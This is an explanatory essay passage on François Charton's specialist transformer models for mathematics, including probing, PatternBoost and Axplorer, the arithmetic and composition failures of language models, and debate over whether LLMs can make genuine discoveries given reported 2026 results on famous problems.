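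Researchers can also look inside the network, often by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some feature off the model's internal vectors. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, found that probes can mislead. She trained transformers on a single Collatz step, and in base 8 a probe could read the remainder of the input n on division by 16 perfectly from an untrained encoder. That remainder depends only on the last two digits of n, so the probe was reading the input. Probing for the leading digit of the answer was more informative, because the probe got it right 99.5% of the time with the trained encoder and 85% with the untrained one.

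She also froze an encoder and trained a new decoder on top of it with only 1,000 numbers. The new decoder reached 96% accuracy on the trained encoder and 27% on a random one, so the trained encoder contained something useful about the task. Evidence of this kind would support the tacit-knowledge reading, but her task had no loops. With enough data, models trained on the single step reached full accuracy in every base she tested. This fits Charton and Narayanan's view that the obstacle is the loops rather than the arithmetic, though she tested only even bases.

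A network's method can sometimes be read from its weights. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, by rank. The rank measures how many independent families of rational solutions a curve has. The input was 128 numbers derived from counting solutions modulo primes. The model was over 99% accurate, and the weights of its most important neuron had a correlation of 0.95 with a formula that number theorists already used to estimate ranks. So a specialist model can learn a general formula from examples. But this formula is a weighted sum, which a neural network computes easily, and it contains no loop of variable length.

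### Whether language models fail differently

Charton contrasts his specialist models with LLMs. In slides from November 2025, he described LLMs as bad at arithmetic, unable to compose and prone to "hallucinate/confabulate". He wrote that they struggle to add whole numbers unless they write out the steps, and that they can multiply only if one of the numbers is short, at most three digits for the original ChatGPT and five "nowadays".

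The point about addition was still true of leading models from 2025. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked several of them to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and "write just the answer". As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. Letting Gemini run code removed most of the errors, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Charton's criticism therefore applies to models that have to answer directly, and much less to models with tools. It may also be out of date, since newer models have replaced the ones Bie and colleagues tested. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) repeats the criticism but relies mostly on studies from 2023 and 2024.

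Models can sometimes compose, meaning that they solve a problem by combining skills they already have separately. Studies from 2026 find that this ability depends on training. According to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model has to meet a skill in combination with others during training before it can use that skill in longer, unfamiliar combinations. Training on short combinations was enough to restore most of the ability. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compares small open models and finds that two training recipes can produce equal knowledge of individual facts but very different success at chaining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks still helped when the test problems had a different structure, but only modestly when they required a new skill.

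These limits resemble the ones Charton found in his own models, which also depend heavily on what the training data covers. Models with these limits can still compose many steps that build on one another, as a long proof requires. By September 2026, OpenAI had published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The contrast on hallucination is weaker than Charton suggests, at least in arithmetic. Bie and colleagues found that two simple mistakes explain 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong sums, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. In one, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways by a few digits. In the other, it gets a borderline carry wrong, for instance by carrying a 1 when a column adds up to only 9.

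Small LLMs can be roughly right too. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several on multiplication. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, against 44% by chance. The Llama and Gemma models they tested did not show this odd-even pattern. But some LLM errors look like hallucinations. A few of the models in Bie and colleagues' study often produced answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

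None of this tests whether LLMs invent theorems or references, which is what many people mean by hallucination. A specialist model that can only output numbers cannot do this. Charton and Narayanan suggest that their models avoid hallucination because they train only on true statements, whereas LLMs learn from text what is plausible. In later slides, Charton poses this as a question ("Because of supervision?"). If the explanation is right, reasoning models should hallucinate less than other LLMs but more than specialist models, since part of their training rewards correct answers.

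The way a model receives numbers affects what it gets right, and this finding does seem to carry over from specialist models to LLMs. What Charton's models get right depends on the base in which numbers are written. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and Bie and colleagues found that it added long numbers more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

The failure to learn a loop probably does not carry over to reasoning models. *Iteration Head*, a study of how transformers learn to write out intermediate steps, argues that repetitive algorithms are hard to learn if a model must predict the result directly, but comparatively easy if it can write out the steps. For the long Collatz step, a reasoning model can write 27, 41, 62, 31 and check whether each number is odd or even, so it never has to know k in advance.

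The LLM's errors are also less regular than the Collatz models' errors. Bie and colleagues found that an LLM makes errors on borderline carries more or less independently, so if it gets each one wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with m of them right with probability (1 − p)^m. A Collatz model, by contrast, gets almost every input right in the classes it has learned and almost every other input wrong. The LLM's errors look like occasional slips in a procedure that mostly works, while the Collatz models lack a procedure for whole classes of inputs.

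## AI as a tool for discovery and the limits of language models

Charton said at the start of his June 2025 lecture that he wanted to "do new math" and "do discovery with AI." Most of his earlier experiments used problems that ordinary software could already solve. In the lecture's abstract, he wrote that models trained only on generated data can also solve "hard and open problems", and that producing the data is the main difficulty.

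In later slides, Charton lists four uses of AI in mathematics: proving theorems, proposing conjectures, generating examples and building intuition about a problem. His own work is mostly on the last two. To build intuition, a researcher trains a model on a hard problem, such as the Collatz sequence, and observes which cases it learns. In a talk in Munich, *Symbolic AI models as a tool for discovery*, Charton (2025) paired the Collatz example with one from particle physics. Generating examples can settle a question because a single construction, such as a graph with the right properties, can refute a conjecture.

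### Searching for constructions

Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024), in *PatternBoost*, described a method for finding constructions by repeating a loop:

1. Generate many random candidates, score them and keep the best.
2. Train a small transformer to write sequences like the ones kept.
3. Sample new candidates from the transformer.
4. Repair and improve each one by local search, a simple program that makes small changes.
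5. Keep the best of the old and new candidates, and return to step 2.

The transformer trains only on good candidates, not on problems paired with their solutions. The method relies on these candidates having something in common.

The first example in the paper is to find the most edges a graph with 20 vertices can have without containing a triangle. The answer is 100, which comes from splitting the vertices into two groups of ten and connecting every vertex to all those in the other group. Adding random edges until any more would create a triangle usually gave about 66 edges, and reached 99 only twice in 40,000 tries. The team trained a tiny transformer on the best quarter of these graphs and sampled 100,000 new sequences. Only 37,000 described a graph of the right size, but after local search had removed the triangles and added edges, 46 graphs had the full 100. Five rounds later, the model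 produced almost nothing except two-group graphs, although nobody had programmed that pattern into it.

Forbidding four-cycles is much harder. A four-cycle is a closed loop through four vertices, A to B to C to D and back to A. Mathematicians already knew that a graph with 33 vertices and no four-cycles can have at most 96 edges. Local search alone reached 89 in 50 million tries. PatternBoost reached 96 after 116.5 million candidates, but it fell short of the best known graphs at 31 and 32 vertices and at every size tested from 34 to 49.

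*Axplorer* (Alfarano and Charton, 2026) presented a faster version of PatternBoost, which Axiom released as open-source software in March 2026. It matched the 33-vertex record after 2.6 million candidates, in 2.5 hours on one graphics processor, for about $3. Charton added in slides from June (*AXPLORER*, 2026) that every run succeeded within eight rounds, whereas only one of more than 100 PatternBoost models had found the graph, after more than three weeks.

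Much of the gain came from a change in notation. PatternBoost described a graph by writing a 0 or 1 for every pair of vertices, and 33 vertices make 528 pairs. Axplorer lists only the edges, of which there are at most 96. With 30 vertices, the edge list reached the best edge count, 85, in four rounds, while the older notation was still at 79 to 81 edges after 30 rounds.

The other important change concerned temperature, a number T that controls how adventurous the sampling is. If the model gives token i a score qᵢ, it writes that token with probability

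pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/T)

At low temperature (T), the model nearly always picks the most probable options, and at high T its choices are spread more evenly. With 29 vertices, T = 0.6 led to a best graph in five rounds, while T = 0.9 never did. T = 0.4 had not done so after 20 rounds, because very low temperatures produce many duplicates. Axplorer therefore starts with a low T and raises it when duplicates appear.

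Both versions still need local search. When the PatternBoost team removed local search from the triangle problem, the best graph after fifty rounds had 48 edges, far fewer than a typical random attempt with local search produces. Even late in training, most graphs that Axplorer's transformer generates contain forbidden four-cycles. Charton writes in the slides that "local search is responsible for discovery". The transformer contributes good starting points for the search.

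On the three problems in the release post, Axplorer matched the best known results or came close, but did not beat them. PatternBoost did produce something new. The six-dimensional hypercube has 64 vertices and 192 edges, and the shortest route between any two vertices takes at most six steps. How many edges must remain if that limit is to hold? In dimension d, a known construction keeps

2^d + C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 2

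edges, where C(d, m) counts the ways to choose m things from d. For d = 6 this is 64 + 20 − 2 = 82, and a conjecture held that nobody could do better. PatternBoost found a graph with 81 edges, the first progress on the problem in 30 years.

Geordie Williamson, a co-author of PatternBoost, has reservations about such tools. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he called past machine learning experiments a "real engineering effort" and extremely difficult for mathematicians without the right background. With LLMs, he can do in 20 minutes what took two weeks two years earlier, though "most of the time it doesn't work". Axplorer removes some of the engineering, but its users still have to program the rules and the local search for each new problem.

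All three of Charton's PatternBoost co-authors have since worked with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM writes programs that build mathematical objects. Across 67 problems, it improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36. In October 2025 Ellenberg, Williamson and others used it on a question about permutations, with Adam Wagner running the system. They found that one of its programs was building huge hypercubes, a structure they had not asked for and did not know was there. A short program is easier to study than a single large graph. In his June slides, Charton mentions such systems under PatternBoost's failures and asks, "Should we still use PatternBoost?"

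### The argument that language models are conservative

Charton bases his case for specialist models partly on a claim about what LLMs cannot do. In a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he called LLMs "conservative" and said the real test is famous, well-studied problems. That test is sensible, since an obscure problem may be open only because few people have tried it, or may already have been solved in a forgotten paper.

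The fullest version of the argument is in Axiom's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* (2025), an essay signed by the company's discovery team and not by Charton personally. The team argues that LLMs are biased toward "interpolating within the known distribution" because they learn from existing text and write one token at a time. In the team's view, this makes them good at incremental progress, such as adapting a proof technique from topology to number theory, but a new theory requires a step outside what exists. The team's example is Galois, who laid the groundwork for group theory when he showed why the formulas for equations of degree three and four have no counterpart at higher degrees. The team concludes that LLMs will not discover the next Galois theory.

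PatternBoost's transformer also writes one token at a time, and the team presents PatternBoost as a way to find new objects, so writing this way cannot be the obstacle to discovery. The argument therefore depends on pre-training, an LLM's first stage of training on text. But the argument's first premise leaves out reinforcement learning, the training with rewards that reasoning models go through afterwards. The team mentions reinforcement learning only in connection with Axiom's own theorem prover.

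The next step in the argument is also weaker than it looks. A bias toward familiar ideas makes unfamiliar ones rare but still possible, and a researcher with a reliable way to check answers can pick out the rare good one. A new idea can also come from what has already been written. Someone who applies a known method to an old problem, where nobody had thought to use it, has had a new idea.

Axiom has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells an alternative to general-purpose LLMs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the company has raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Others at Axiom make the same case. Turing Post's summary of an interview with the chief executive compares LLMs to secretaries, good at retrieval but bad at new mathematics, and the Axiom mathematician Ken Ono called them "stochastic parrots" in Physics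 Today. The commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but agreement within one company adds little evidence for it.

### Famous problems in 2026

The results of 2026 tested the claim in the way Charton had proposed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the limit was about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, and the model showed more are possible. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), OpenAI said the model had brought "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory" to an elementary geometric question. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

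Another result from that spring fits the word "conservative" even less well. The amateur mathematician Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem with no further information. People had worked on the problem for 60 years, and mathematicians had kept to Erdős's own framing, based on probability. The LLM used a different approach and proved it in less than a page.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was found in July with Anthropic's model Fable. Under the conjecture, any polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point) can be undone by another polynomial map. The counterexample disproves this in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The counterexample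 is a construction, the kind of object for which Charton had recommended specialist models.

The two biggest results came in the autumn. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by the start of 2026 (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were both on the list.

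In September, an internal LLM at OpenAI proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations with an external force can blow up, or break down in finite time. One day earlier, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had announced a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit for the Euler construction to ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen thinks this supports the view that new ideas from LLMs should be a source of communal pride for mathematicians. But Buckmaster's remark concerns only the Euler construction, so it does not show where OpenAI's model got its ideas.

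Lausson (2026) reports in *« Si un humain avait fait ça, ce serait la médaille Fields »* that OpenAI followed on 6 October with 722 manuscripts from an internal model, including one on progress toward the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2, and it governs how regularly the primes are distributed. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

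In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the first reactions, Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was similar, but the Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to the proof's "new ideas". The proof is consistent with the premise that LLMs rely heavily on existing work, but it is evidence against the conclusion that they cannot help to produce anything new.

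Alpöge's result is weaker evidence about what an LLM can do alone, because he worked with Claude for months and guided it with expert knowledge, so some of the ideas may be his. Price's result and OpenAI's October results are better evidence. Price supplied only the problem, and most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, according to Torres.

### Learning from rewarded attempts

PatternBoost's loop suggests how a model might improve on its original data. In Axplorer's run on 33 vertices, the best graphs in the starting data had 87 edges. After five rounds of sampling, repair and selection, the collection included one with 96. The later models had trained on graphs that no human had supplied and that were better than any in the starting data.

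Reward training for reasoning models has the same outline. The model tries a problem many times, a checker finds the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. But in PatternBoost every extra edge raises the score, while a proof is often simply right or wrong, so a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. PatternBoost also gets new material from local search, whereas a reasoning model has to find improvements while working through intermediate steps or by using tools.

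Such a loop can also reduce the variety of a model's output. After many rounds, Axplorer sometimes produces only copies of one graph with the vertices renumbered, and then it stops learning. Reward training could likewise reinforce a few familiar methods. The 2026 results show that LLMs can solve famous problems even though their training starts from human text. But the results do not separate the effect of reward training from those of larger models, longer computation and expert help, so they do not prove that rewards enabled LLMs to go beyond their training data.

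### What Charton has said since

Charton's public statements changed little during the first half of 2026. In the Physics World article of 29 May, he said LLMs had "proven their worth at literature search". He also called theory building "completely out of reach right now" and said a breakthrough "still depends on the mathematician". The article appeared a week after the unit distance result, though he may have given his comments earlier.

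In the June slides, Charton acknowledges "a few spectacular results (Erdos)", but lists them beside "a lot of crowdsourced noise" and still describes LLMs as having "a strong bias towards past research". That month, Le Figaro interviewed him and his co-author Amaury Hayat, under a headline quoting someone as saying that nobody had imagined things would go so fast. *Amaury Hayat and François Charton were interviewed in Le Figaro*, a notice from their laboratory, CERMICS, repeats the quotation without naming the speaker, so the quotation is not evidence that Charton changed his mind. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the autumn results.

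His claim about theory building is harder to test than the one about famous problems. The mathematician Gabriel Peyré offers some support for it in *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »* (2026), written two days after the Riemann proof appeared. He accepted that AI can find proofs he would not have found, but thought it still had much room to improve at asking the right questions and sensing which connections are worth exploring, which is how mathematicians build new concepts.

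On the other hand, hard problems sometimes force people to invent theory, as Andrew Wiles did to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Riemann proof may contain theory that nobody has yet recognized. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) links to a 265-page draft guide he wrote with AI help. The guide reduces the hypothesis to an inequality about prime powers, and that inequality to thirteen statements. It proves none of the thirteen outright and leaves the full argument to the Lean code. Until mathematicians understand that code, they cannot tell whether the proof combines existing theories in a new way or introduces new theory.
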